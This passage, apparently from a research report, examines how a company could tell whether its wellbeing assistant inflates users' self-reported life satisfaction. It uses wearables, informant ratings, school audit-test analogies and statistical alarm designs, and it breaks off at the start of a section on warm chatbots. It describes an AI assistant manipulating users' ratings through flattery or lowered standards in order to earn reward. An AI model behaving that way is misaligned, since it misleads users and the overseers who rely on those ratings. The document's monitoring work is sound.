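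In the examination week, students reported more stress and worse moods, but their bodies were less aroused, with a lower maximum heart rate and fewer skin conductance responses. Yet at individual moments, more stress about events or activities went with larger skin conductance responses. The researchers attribute the lower arousal to students having less enjoyment during examinations, since enjoyment also arouses the body. But in their analysis, lower positive mood accounts for only about 7 per cent of the fall in the size of skin conductance responses, so most of it remains unexplained. If an assistant had persuaded these students to report feeling calm, the wristband data would have seemed to confirm their reports.

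The team also trained a model for each student to identify which week a survey moment came from. Guessing would be wrong about half the time. The error rate was 33 per cent using mood ratings, 36 per cent using wristband data and 30 per cent using both. It was higher, at 43 per cent, using direct questions about stress.

The wristband's apparently good result could reflect something peculiar to a particular week, such as warmer weather or a looser strap, because each student had only one week of each kind. When the researchers tested models on students whose data they had not used in training, the errors rose to 46, 48 and 42 per cent, and the wristband model did no better than chance.

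To train a separate model for each user, a company would need to know which of Ruth's weeks were bad. Tutunji's team had an examination timetable, but the company mostly has Ruth's own ratings, and a model trained on inflated ratings would learn to reproduce them.

### Watches against momentary reports

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison here. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and answered questions on their phones four times a day. The analysis included 709 to 781 students, depending on the measure. The table gives the average association within a person, in standard deviations. The last column is an estimate based on how much the association varied across students, assuming, as the paper's model does, that this variation follows a bell curve.

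| Student's rating | Watch measure | Association | Students with a link in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slept well last night | Hours of sleep | 0.26 | about 6% |
| Tired right now | "Body battery" energy score | −0.08 | about 17% |
| Stressed right now | Stress score | 0.03 | about 35% |

The figure for tiredness is negative, as expected, since tired people should have less energy. Self-reported stress had almost no relationship with the watch score. A student who reported one point more stress on a seven-point scale had a watch score only half a point higher on a scale of 100. Averaging the watch data over longer or shorter periods made little difference.

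One likely reason is that the watch infers stress largely from heart activity. Eiko Fried, who worked on the study, points out in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) that a faster heartbeat can mean excitement as easily as fear. The body can also be under strain that a person wouldn't call stress. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which the watch's stress scores rose after vaccination even in people who reported no side effects. The students' answers were imperfect too, since a single question can't cover everything people mean by stress.

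The manufacturer's formula is secret. About 57 per cent of the scores fell in the range labelled as resting, with a sharp break at the upper limit. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the formula avoids telling wearers too often that they're stressed, and may aim at a pleasant experience as well as accuracy. If so, the company would be checking a product designed to please its users against scores that were also partly designed to please them.

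### How much a disagreement can show

Suppose Ruth reports a lasting fall in stress of one standard deviation of her usual variation. If she's right, the average association of 0.026 predicts that her watch's stress score will fall by 0.026 standard deviations. If the assistant has changed only her answers, the score shouldn't change at all. For the predicted fall to be twice its standard error, the company would need this many independent readings both before and after the change:

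2 × (2 / 0.026)² ≈ 12,000

At four readings a day, that is about eight years on each side. Ruth may also be among the third of people whose score moves the wrong way. So a lack of improvement in her watch's readings is almost no evidence that her report is inflated.

For sleep, the same calculation gives about 120 nights on each side. Collecting that much data is slow but possible, so a sleep tracker could eventually cast doubt on a person's claim to be sleeping better. It would be a poorer check on life satisfaction, which depends on many things besides sleep. Poh and colleagues, whose participants also wore fitness trackers, found no significant link even between sleep duration and smiling.

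A company with many users is in a better position, because one reading before and one after from each of 12,000 people would provide as much information as Ruth's sixteen years. To compare the average changes under two randomly assigned versions of the assistant, the company would need about 24,000 users per version for the stress score and about 240 per version for sleep. If one version raised ratings of sleep quality but recorded sleep was the same in both groups, the company would have good reason to ask whether that version had changed how people answer.

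Averaging over more users reduces noise, but it doesn't correct a marker that moves in the wrong direction. In the examination study, the average over 83 students was clear, but anyone who took arousal as a sign of stress would have misread it. Before relying on a marker, the company should check which way it moves during events whose effect on people is already known.

The company also has to decide whether the assistant may see the data. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a stress-support chatbot that used readings from a smart ring. The chatbot was instructed to put the user's own account first when the two differed. That's sensible in a conversation, because a reading is weak evidence about one person. But the chatbot referred to users' physical activity in 72 per cent of sessions. Someone who has just been told that their body is recovering well may report less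 stress as a result. Their self-report would then agree with the ring because the chatbot had passed on its readings. Keeping the data from the assistant would prevent this, though the assistant could still encourage whatever behaviour the ring records.

### Privacy and consent

Video of faces is an intrusive way to check a rating. Participants in the smile study could review every clip and delete any they didn't want to share, and the typical participant approved 84 per cent. The consent form included a warning that others might identify them from the footage. Poh and colleagues propose calculating the smile score on the phone in future versions, without storing or sending video. The company would still receive a record of how much each user smiles, and the researchers warn that such technology could be used for surveillance or manipulation.

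Informed consent may also make the measure less accurate. The smile data came from a project on heart-rate monitoring, and participants had agreed to general research without knowing that anyone would study their smiles. Poh and colleagues count this as a strength, because people who know their expressions are being measured may change them. A company that told users what the camera was for would lose that advantage.

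## School test scores checked by a second test

American schools provide the best-documented case of a gap between two measures showing that one is inflated. Many states judge schools by their students' scores on a state test, and some have tied teachers' pay or students' graduation to the results. To find out whether rising scores reflect learning, researchers compare them with scores on an audit test, a second test that carries few or no rewards. The state test corresponds to Ruth's own rating, and the audit test to her sister's.

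In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) imagines an employer who wants interns with large vocabularies and tests applicants on 40 words. Someone who has seen the list teaches applicants those words before the test. Their scores rise, but their vocabularies barely grow. Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in the knowledge the scores are meant to measure. The 40 words were a good sample of the applicants' vocabularies until someone taught them those words. Testing the same applicants on 40 other words would reveal the inflation.

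### What should carry over

Koretz argues that if teachers work harder or find better methods, their students should also do better on other tests and outside school. Other kinds of preparation may help only on the test itself. One is coaching, which concentrates on unimportant details of the test. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) gives the example of a Massachusetts test-preparation book that advised students to memorise the triangles 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers. A student who does this can get the marks without understanding the theorem.

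Another is reallocation, in which teachers spend more time on topics that the test emphasises and less on the rest. Students do learn the favoured topics, but their scores no longer represent the whole subject. Koretz and Béguin describe this with two weights. A topic's test weight is how much the score rises when performance on that topic improves. Its inference weight is how much the topic matters to the conclusion people draw from the score.

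Suppose algebra and geometry matter equally, but algebra makes up 80 per cent of the state test. Teachers move time from geometry to algebra, and performance rises by 10 points in algebra and falls by 6 in geometry.

gain on the state test = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8

gain in mathematics = 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2

An audit test that weighted the topics equally would show a gain of 2 points, so the other 4.8 points of the 6.8-point gain are inflation. But an audit test with the same 80–20 split would also show a gain of 6.8, leaving no gap between the two tests. A good audit test therefore covers the same subject without repeating the first test's peculiarities.

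### Texas and Kentucky

In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state test rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the test to graduate, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a paper from the research organisation RAND, compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). A sample of students in each state takes this federal test. Each student answers only some of the questions, and trained administrators give the test instead of the students' own teachers.

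Kentucky introduced its own test, KIRIS, in 1992 and had replaced it by 1998, according to Education Week (2001). Teachers could receive money if scores improved. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Koretz and Barron examined whether the large gains were real. In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016), Koretz, Jennings and colleagues list that study among those that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as gains on NAEP. They also cite a review by Hambleton and colleagues, the source of the Kentucky figures below. All gains are in standard deviations.

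| Fourth-grade reading | Gain on the state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, white students, 1994–98 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Texas, students of colour, 1994–98 | up to 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Kentucky | about 0.75 | none |

Texas's NAEP gains in reading were close to the national trend, but in fourth-grade mathematics its students gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national improvement. Their gains on the state test were much larger. Carnoy (2000) points out that Texas and North Carolina made the largest average NAEP gains of any states. So inflation and real learning can happen together, even when the gap between the two tests is large.

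The two tests also gave different results on whether Black students were catching up with white students. On NAEP, the difference in fourth-grade reading was about one standard deviation in 1998, slightly more than in 1994. On the state test, it was about half as large and shrinking quickly. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have done more test preparation, and they cite a survey in which teachers in low-scoring schools reported doing more of it. An assistant has a similar incentive to raise the ratings of users who rate their lives badly, so a company should separately examine the gap between self-reported and externally measured wellbeing for those users.

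In Koretz, Barron and colleagues' *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Kentucky teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

### When students agree but schools don't

Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Students who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. But the schools' average scores on the state test were almost unrelated to their averages on the other tests, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21. The schools' averages on the three other tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88.

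This is the reverse of the smiling study, where averages could agree even if individuals' moods and smiles were nearly unrelated. Averaging over a school's students removes individual luck but keeps the effect of anything the school did to all of them. If weaker schools coached more, coaching would also offset the real differences between schools. In these data, schools with very many poor students did better than schools with a moderate number on the state mathematics test, but not on the other mathematics test.

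Klein and colleagues were rightly reluctant to generalise from 20 schools in one part of Texas. With so few schools, the observed correlation could easily be near zero even if the true correlation were 0.4. Still, a company that checked only whether individual users' ratings agreed with their informants' ratings could miss an assistant that had inflated users' ratings across whole groups.

### Different content and less effort

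The main objection is that the tests differ, so their gains should differ too. A panel convened by NAEP's governing board argued that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because differences in format and difficulty could limit how closely the two match. Koretz and Béguin reply that this confuses the test with its purpose. Parents want to know whether their children can do mathematics, and a gain that disappears when the question format changes doesn't show that. This answers the point about format, but a state may also teach worthwhile topics that NAEP leaves out, and progress on those would be real.

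Students may also try less hard on NAEP because nothing depends on the result. Klein and colleagues answer that this should lower NAEP scores by about the same amount every year, which leaves the gain unchanged. That answer fails if effort changes over time. If students try harder on the state test each year as they learn its consequences, state scores will rise faster than NAEP scores even without coaching.

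Researchers also disagree about what causes score inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* attributes it more to lax test security than to high stakes. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, since keeping the questions secure would do little about narrow teaching, but a gap between the two tests doesn't show which cause is responsible.

The audit test can also mislead if weaker students don't take it. Between 1994 and 1998, the share of Kentucky fourth-graders whom schools left out of the NAEP reading test rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent, while the average score rose by 5.9 points. Leaving out weak readers could have produced some of that rise. Lauress Wise used the excluded students' results on the state test to estimate how they would have scored, and Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the gain remained. A company would have a similar problem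 if users whose lives were getting worse lost touch with their informants. The average informant rating would rise because those users were missing, which could hide inflated self-reports unless the company compared the same users throughout.

A small gap is not unusual either. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. At that rate, the gap would grow by 0.10 in four years. The Texas reading gap grew by 0.18 for white students and by as much as 0.34 for students of colour.

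The 0.05 may itself include inflation, so it isn't a clean baseline. The researchers treat it as a description, since it could also arise from schools teaching the material their own state tests. They estimate a correlation of 0.47 between states' true gains on the two tests, but errors they couldn't measure in the state scores may have hidden a stronger link.

### Audit questions inside the main test

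NAEP covers only a few grades, skips years and gives no scores for individual schools. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose putting audit questions into the state test itself, so that the same students answer both kinds of question on the same day and with the same motivation. Some audit questions would cover topics that the test usually omits. Others would present a familiar topic in an unfamiliar way, for example in a Pythagoras question that needs a calculator and has no whole-number answer. If students improve on the usual questions but not on the audit questions, the scores are probably inflated.

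Including audit questions from the first year provides a baseline from before anyone has coached. But the designers must then guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn the audit questions too. One proposed design makes this less likely by trying out several sets of audit questions in the first year and then rotating them.

Questions added later can target known tricks, but then it's hard to tell whether students do badly on them because of coaching or because the questions are difficult. Reusing old questions for comparison doesn't help if students have practised them. Researchers could try both kinds of question on uncoached students in another state, but schools there would have little reason to take part. Otherwise, researchers can only check whether the shortfall is larger in groups where they expect more coaching.

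Koretz and Barron had made a similar comparison in Kentucky, between new questions and reused ones. In three of four mathematics comparisons, students at schools with larger gains did somewhat worse on the new questions, relative to the reused ones, than students at other schools. There was no such pattern in reading. The new questions resembled the reused ones, so coaching may have helped students with both and made the difference look smaller.

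Purpose-built audit questions were first tried in New York, where eighth-grade mathematics scores had risen nearly seven times as much on the state test as on NAEP. Koretz and colleagues placed six audit questions in versions of a trial test, and later up to four in each version of the real test. A third study used questions on topics the state had only just begun to test. The researchers had no baseline, so they looked at students who had scored just below the pass mark the year before, because teachers had the most to gain from coaching them.

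In many of the trials, these students did worse on the audit questions, relative to the usual ones, than other students did. The size of the difference was also linked to school poverty. Some trials showed no such difference. This is unsurprising with so few audit questions, but it means the method is promising rather than reliable.

An app company could do the same. If the assistant's reward depends on Ruth's answer about her life as a whole, the company could sometimes ask how often she felt left out that week, using questions it had tried before the assistant's launch and never used to reward the assistant. This would help catch an assistant that had learned to raise one answer, but not one that made all her self-reports more positive.

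### Which conditions wellbeing measures meet

The comparison with NAEP was informative partly because Texas teachers gained little by raising NAEP scores. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, call NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", though teachers were under far less pressure to raise NAEP scores than state test scores. Informant ratings and sleep records can also be under little pressure if the company never trains the assistant on them. However, they are less isolated than NAEP, because the assistant talks to Ruth every evening and Ruth talks to her sister.

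The two tests also covered much the same subjects. A sister's rating of Ruth's life matches the subject of Ruth's own rating reasonably well, but Ruth's hours of sleep do not. Self-ratings and informant ratings agree about as closely as Texas students' scores on the state test and the other tests did. But the three other tests agreed strongly about schools, while the wellbeing studies compare individuals. Those studies therefore don't show that informants would rank groups of users as consistently.

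Lowered standards can raise Ruth's rating, but they can't help a student get a sum right. A gap between wellbeing measures therefore has more possible explanations than a gap between mathematics test scores.

Having large groups is the easiest condition for a popular app to meet, provided enough users have informants. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 students per state in each subject and grade, but the error in a state's two-year change is still about as large as the average gap of 0.05. That gap became clear only when reardon and colleagues combined 628 comparisons.

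The company must also want to know whether the gains are real. Koretz and Béguin note that everyone in the school system benefits from rising scores, while audit questions can only confirm the gains or shrink them. They conclude that such audits need either a change in policy or a party with no stake in the scores. A company that advertises its users' rising wellbeing would have the same reason to avoid an audit.

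## Setting an alarm threshold: a worked example

Suppose the company behind Ruth's assistant has 10,000 users, each with one informant, and is about to release a new version. Users and informants rate the user's life satisfaction just before the release and again eight weeks later. The company never trains the assistant on the informants' answers. The company has to decide how far the gap between a user's rating and the informant's may widen before someone looks into it.

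### How far the gap moves by itself

Standardise both measures so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and assume that they correlate at 0.42, the average agreement between self-ratings and informant ratings. Then:

standard deviation of the gap = √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.42) = √1.16 ≈ 1.08

Because the alarm depends on changes in the gap, we also need to know how stable gaps are when nobody is manipulating anything. Assume that users' gaps in week one correlate at 0.7 with their gaps in week eight. Then:

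standard deviation of the change = √(1.16 × 2 × (1 − 0.7)) = √0.696 ≈ 0.83

The figure of 0.7 is a high estimate. If 15 per cent of each measure's variance is noise, as with the three-question scale, noise makes up 0.30 of the gap's variance of 1.16. Even if everything else about the gap stayed fixed, repeated measurements of it would correlate at only 0.74.

We can make a rough estimate from how consistently people answer over time:

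gap's correlation with itself = (same rater at two times − different raters at two times) / (1 − 0.42)

In the 1996 study described earlier, people's life-satisfaction ratings on two occasions correlated at 0.77. If informants are equally consistent, and wellbeing changes so little that different raters' scores still correlate at 0.42 across the eight weeks, the gap's stability is 0.60. It could be much lower for questions about feelings. *Regional COVID-19 measures and effects on subjective well-being in Germany* gives a correlation of only 0.54, over four to seven weeks, for a scale of how often people had recently felt angry, worried, happy or sad. With that correlation, the gap's stability would be about 0.2.

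Studies with several raters offer another rough guide. The correlations in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Self-Control* imply that the gap between mothers' and teachers' ratings of children's self-control correlates at about 0.4 with the same gap two to three years later. But that is a much longer interval, and many of the children had probably changed teachers. I'll use 0.7 below, which favours the alarm.

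### One user

Suppose the company accepts a false alarm for 5 per cent of unaffected users. If changes in the gap follow a bell curve, 5 per cent of them lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The alarm should therefore go off when a gap widens by 1.645 × 0.834, or about 1.37.

On Ruth's 0-to-10 scale, one standard deviation is about 1.7 points, the conversion used earlier for the mood experiments, so the threshold is about 2.3 points. Ruth's gap widened by 2 points, which wouldn't set off the alarm. About 8 per cent of unaffected users would show a change at least as large as hers.

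Psychotherapists face the same problem when a client's score improves and they want to know whether the client has changed. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed dividing the change by the amount that scores typically move through measurement error alone. They called the result the reliable change index:

reliable change index = (second score − first score) / [standard deviation × √(2 × (1 − retest reliability))]

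In their example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a retest reliability of 0.80. Dividing the 15-point rise by 4.74 gives an index of 3.16. An index above 1.96 would be unlikely without real change. The gap threshold uses the same formula, with a standard deviation of 1.08 and a reliability of 0.7. Ruth's index is 1.41, which is below the cut-off of 1.645. The cut-off is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the company is looking for change in one direction only.

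Jacobson and Truax also wanted clients to end up closer to the healthy average than to the average for people with the problem. The client in their example improved reliably but did not get that far. The company could similarly require that the gap end up unusually wide, as well as having widened. This would avoid flagging users who gave a low first rating in a bad week and then returned to normal. But it would miss inflation in the self-ratings of users whose informants had always rated them higher than they rated themselves.

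If the new version inflates the ratings of 1 per cent of users by one standard deviation, the gaps of those 100 people widen by 1 on average instead of 0. Each of them has about a 33 per cent chance of passing 1.37, so the alarm catches about 33. It also goes off for 5 per cent of the other 9,900 users, which is 495 people. Only 33 of the 528 alarms, or about 6 per cent, are true.

This figure is low mostly because inflation is rare. If the assistant inflated the self-reports of 10 per cent of users, 42 per cent of alarms would be true. The company won't know the real rate, and it can't estimate it from the alarms unless it already knows how often they go off without manipulation. A less stable gap makes the results worse. At a stability of 0.4, the threshold rises to 1.94 and the alarm catches 21 of the 100.

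Asking people more often helps more than adjusting the threshold. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) collected reports from 42 people at 3,512 randomly chosen moments. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but each person's average tended to be highly stable.

Suppose users and informants answer weekly, and the company compares the average gap in the four weeks before the release with the average in the four weeks after. Assume the unstable part of the gap, which is 30 per cent of its variance, is independent from week to week. Averaging cuts the variance of that part to a quarter, so the standard deviation of the change falls from 0.83 to 0.42. The table shows the results for 10,000 users, 100 of them inflated by one standard deviation.

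| Ratings compared | False-alarm rate | Widening needed | Inflated users caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One before, one after | 5% | 1.37 | 33 | 495 | 6% |
| One before, one after | 1% | 1.94 | 13 | 99 | 12% |
| One before, one after | 0.1% | 2.58 | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Four before, four after | 5% | 0.69 | 77 | 495 | 14% |
| Four before, four after | 1% | 0.97 | 53 | 99 | 35% |
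| Four before, four after | 0.1% | 1.29 | 24 | 10 | 71% |

The alarm in the last row performs respectably, but it still misses three-quarters of the inflated users. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a bad month affects four ratings in a row and averaging doesn't remove the effect.

The right row depends on what the company does after an alarm. In the first row, it follows up with 15 unaffected users for every inflated user it finds. That may be acceptable if the follow-up is a short questionnaire, but not if it's a worrying phone call.

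### Why an unreliable gap can still be useful

Difference scores have a poor reputation among psychologists because they are often unreliable. Reliability here means the share of the variation between people that isn't noise. For two equally reliable measures, it is:

reliability of the gap = (reliability of each measure − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If both measures have a reliability of 0.85 and their correlation is 0.42, the gap between them has a reliability of 0.74. This figure falls as the correlation rises, because subtraction removes what the measures share and leaves the noise. Changes in the gap are much less reliable, because the gap contains noise at both times. In the example, the change has a variance of 0.696, of which 0.60 is noise, so its reliability is only about 0.14.

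The change can still be useful. Lord (1958) argued in *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores* that a difference between two test scores can be quite useful even when it is very unreliable, and worked out how often it would lead to correct judgments about individual students.

The case is stronger for groups. Suppose the assistant inflates everyone's rating by exactly 0.2. Because the inflation is uniform, it adds nothing to the reliability of the change, but it raises the average by 0.2, which can be detected in a large enough group. *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989) warns against making too much of this "statistical legerdemain", because noise in the original measures still weakens the test. A company can't make up for a careless questionnaire just by having many users.

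### Many users

Suppose the company randomly gives some users the new version and leaves the others on the old one. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average inflation of 0.2 standard deviations, using a two-sided test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The number of users it needs in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.696 / 0.2² ≈ 273

In this formula, 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Averaging four weekly ratings before and after would reduce the required number to about 70, if the errors are independent. Both figures count only users with an informant. In the Estonian survey, fewer than three people in ten had one. At that rate, the company would have to assign about 950 users to each version to get 273 pairs.

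If the gap's stability is below 0.5, subtracting the first gap adds more noise than it removes. At a stability of 0.4, the company would need about 546 users per group to compare changes but only 455 to compare the final gaps. Comparing only the final gaps is fair because random assignment should have made the groups' gaps about equal at the start.

So the test is nearly useless for Ruth alone but works well for a group of a few hundred people. However, it detects changes in the average, which can hide harm confined to a few users. Inflating the self-reports of 1 per cent of users by a full standard deviation raises the average by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the company would need about 109,000 users per group to detect that.

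### Checking every week

A company with a live dashboard won't wait eight weeks for one test. If it makes 52 independent weekly checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Real checks reuse earlier data, so they aren't independent and the true figure is lower, but it's still far above 5 per cent. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with no true effects and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced a false positive in about 35 per cent of simulations.

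The alternative in that study, an anytime-valid test, kept the false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. It requires stronger evidence at each look, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within the limit however often someone checks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed p-values of this kind for online experiments, in which companies randomly show people different versions of a product. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service based on this method that Adobe released for its customers. The app company could use the same approach to compare two versions of its assistant every week.

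For a single user, a better fit is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories use to notice when a machine has drifted. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains the procedure. Each week, the analyst measures how far the gap is above its usual level, in standard deviations of its ordinary weekly variation, then subtracts an allowance, k, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it is reset to zero. If it passes a limit, h, the analyst raises the alarm. The allowance is normally half the shift to be detected, and a common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5.

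In the example, the unstable part of Ruth's gap has a standard deviation of √(1.16 × 0.3) ≈ 0.59, which is almost exactly one point on her scale. Suppose her gap is usually 0 and rises like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

The total passes 5 in week eight. Comparing the first and last weeks missed this rise because it left out the six weeks in between. A chart that signals only on single extreme readings would also be slow. It takes about 44 checks on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with about 10 for a CUSUM, though it's slightly faster for very large shifts.

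According to the SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a CUSUM with these settings that detects only increases gives a false alarm once every 931 checks on average, or once in 18 years for Ruth. An inflation of one standard deviation, or 1.7 points, would set it off in about five weeks.

But 9,900 unaffected users would together produce about 550 false alarms a year. With the allowance matched more closely to a 1.7-point shift (k = 0.75, h = 4.5), false alarms fall to about 120 a year and detection takes just under six weeks. If all 100 inflated users stayed inflated long enough for the chart to detect them, nearly half of the year's alarms would be true.

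These figures assume that the company knows each user's normal gap and that weekly errors are independent. Both assumptions are hard to meet. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) used a baseline of 300 daily ratings in its simulations of mood charts for depression. Collecting that many ratings at one a week would take almost six years. If a bad spell lasts a month, the errors in those weeks are related, and they add up in the running total just as inflation would.

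First ratings can also be a poor baseline. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* describes an "initial elevation bias", in which people report more negative feelings at first than later. Their wellbeing would seem to improve within weeks, and the gap would widen unless informants' answers drifted in the same way. The company should leave out the first few ratings and collect its baseline before the new version arrives.

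Charts for individuals have had modest results even with serious illness. Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, applied them to 10,213 days of phone location data from 28 people with bipolar disorder. Clinicians had identified 46 depressive and manic episodes. No location measure reliably achieved more than 70 per cent on both sensitivity (the share of real cases flagged) and specificity (the share of normal periods not flagged). Even with 70 per cent on both, almost 98 per cent of alerts would be false if only 1 per cent of users were affected.

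### Separating manipulation from innocent causes

Life events can also set off an alarm. In one person's chart in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, a rise in sadness seemed to follow a grandmother's death and a Covid lockdown. The gap should react less than a mood rating because Ruth's sister would also know about such a death, but the two of them may not respond equally.

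Schreuder and colleagues tried adjusting mood charts for such events by comparing each day with earlier days of the same kind, such as weekends or days when something bad had happened. When events had strong effects, the adjusted charts gave earlier warning of depression. But when the simulation misrecorded whether events had happened, false alarms came sooner. A company could adjust for a new informant or a tracker update, which it can record accurately. Adjusting for bad days inferred from Ruth's conversations with the assistant would be less reliable.

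Random assignment controls for unrecorded events, such as bereavements and software updates, because they should be about as common in both groups. It also controls for slow drift in the gap between self-reports and external measures. *The role of smartphones in adolescent-parent discrepancy in reporting adolescents' internalizing problems* found that, among children who had phones, children's and parents' reports of the children's anxiety and low mood moved further apart over several years. The children increasingly reported more problems than their parents did, so a similar drift among app users would hide inflation.

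Comparing people who chose the assistant with people who didn't is a poor substitute. Eid describes a case in which happier people are more likely to sign up for a wellbeing programme. Even if both groups improve equally, a standard adjustment for their first ratings can make the programme look beneficial, because those ratings contain error.

If the old and new versions both inflate ratings by 0.2, comparing them won't reveal the inflation. Adding a third group with no assistant would reveal it. But the members of that group and their informants would know that the group had no assistant, so their hopes and disappointments could affect their answers.

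That third group would also let the company measure the gap's stability instead of assuming it is 0.7. *Ask autistic adolescents too* used the untreated groups from two trials this way, to measure how consistently adolescents and their parents answered over two to three months.

Random assignment can establish that the new version widened the gap, but it can't show how. The version might flatter people just before they answer, lower their standards, or help them in ways their informants haven't noticed. Three further tests can help separate these explanations.

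**Asking at unpredictable moments** shows whether the assistant has been preparing users for the question. A separate system picks the time at random and doesn't tell the assistant. If the gap shrinks, some of it probably came from the mood or topic just before the rating. The question has to stay the same. *Global reports of well being overestimate aggregated daily states of well being* found that people rated an ordinary fortnight higher when they looked back on it as a whole than when they rated each day. If a company replaced Ruth's weekly question with daily ones, her ratings would probably fall even if the assistant had never influenced them.

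To see how long the effect lasts, the company could ask a random half of willing users to stop using the assistant for two weeks. By the end, any lift in mood should have faded, but a changed standard or a real improvement should remain. The break itself will make some people feel worse because they miss the assistant. If their informants notice, both ratings will fall.

Asking users to rate fixed descriptions of other people's lives, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes, shows whether the users' standards have changed. Suppose Ruth reads about Daniel, who sleeps badly, has two close friends and worries about his rent. She rates his life 4 in week one and 6 in week eight. The description hasn't changed, so the extra two points suggest that she now uses the scale more generously. Her rating of her own life also rose by two points, so subtracting the change in Daniel's rating leaves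 no improvement.

This subtraction assumes that Ruth judges Daniel by the standard she uses for herself. An assistant that told her most people sleep badly would probably raise both ratings. An assistant that told her she was doing well for someone who had been through so much might raise only her own. Her ratings of Daniel are also noisy, so the company should use several descriptions and compare group averages.

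The table sets out what I'd expect each test to show if there were only one cause.

| Cause of the wider gap | Asking at unpredictable moments | Two-week break | Ratings of fixed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood just before the question | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Little change |
| Lower standards for everyone | Gap stays | Gap mostly stays | Ratings rise |
| Lower standards for oneself only | Gap stays | Gap mostly stays | Little change |
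| Real improvement that the informant hasn't seen | Gap stays | Gap stays at first | Little change |
| Informant has lost touch | Gap stays | Gap may shrink if they meet more | Little change |

Real improvement and lower standards for oneself produce almost the same pattern. They may become easier to tell apart over time, since an informant should eventually notice a real improvement. None of the tests can show whether a change in standards was good for the user.

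### What an alarm should set off

An alarm about Ruth alone is weak evidence, so the response should do little harm if the alarm is false. The company could first check whether her informant or her tracker had changed. It could then ask her a few extra questions, without using her answers to reward the assistant, and ask her sister whether they still see each other as often. It shouldn't tell Ruth that her happiness isn't real, or tell her sister how Ruth answered. Schreuder and colleagues question whether to trust a single warning that doesn't persist, and the company could easily wait for another few weeks of ratings.

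A difference between randomly assigned groups justifies a stronger response. The company should stop giving the new version to more people and stop rewarding the assistant for higher ratings until it knows why the gap widened. With users' permission, reviewers could read conversations from the hours before a rating, without knowing which version produced them. If they find that the new version brings up pleasant topics on Sunday evenings, the company can fix that behavior.

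The company can withdraw a version because of its effects, without proving that the assistant meant to mislead anyone. A habit of reassuring people on Sundays could develop in training without anybody planning it. But the company shouldn't announce that it has caught the assistant manipulating people when it has found only a gap of 0.2, which is no larger than many ordinary response shifts.

The company should write down the threshold and the response before the release, when nobody knows which result would be convenient. People who don't benefit from rising ratings should decide whether to act, for the reason Koretz and Béguin gave about schools. Engineers shouldn't keep adjusting the assistant until the alarm stops, because that would amount to training it on the informants' answers.

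## Two multi-week trials of warm and flattering chatbots

Two recent trials randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot and followed them for several weeks. One trial varied how warm the chatbot was, and the other varied how readily it agreed with people. Participants rated the chatbot after each session and also answered questions about their lives, so we can see whether the two kinds of answer changed together.

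### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

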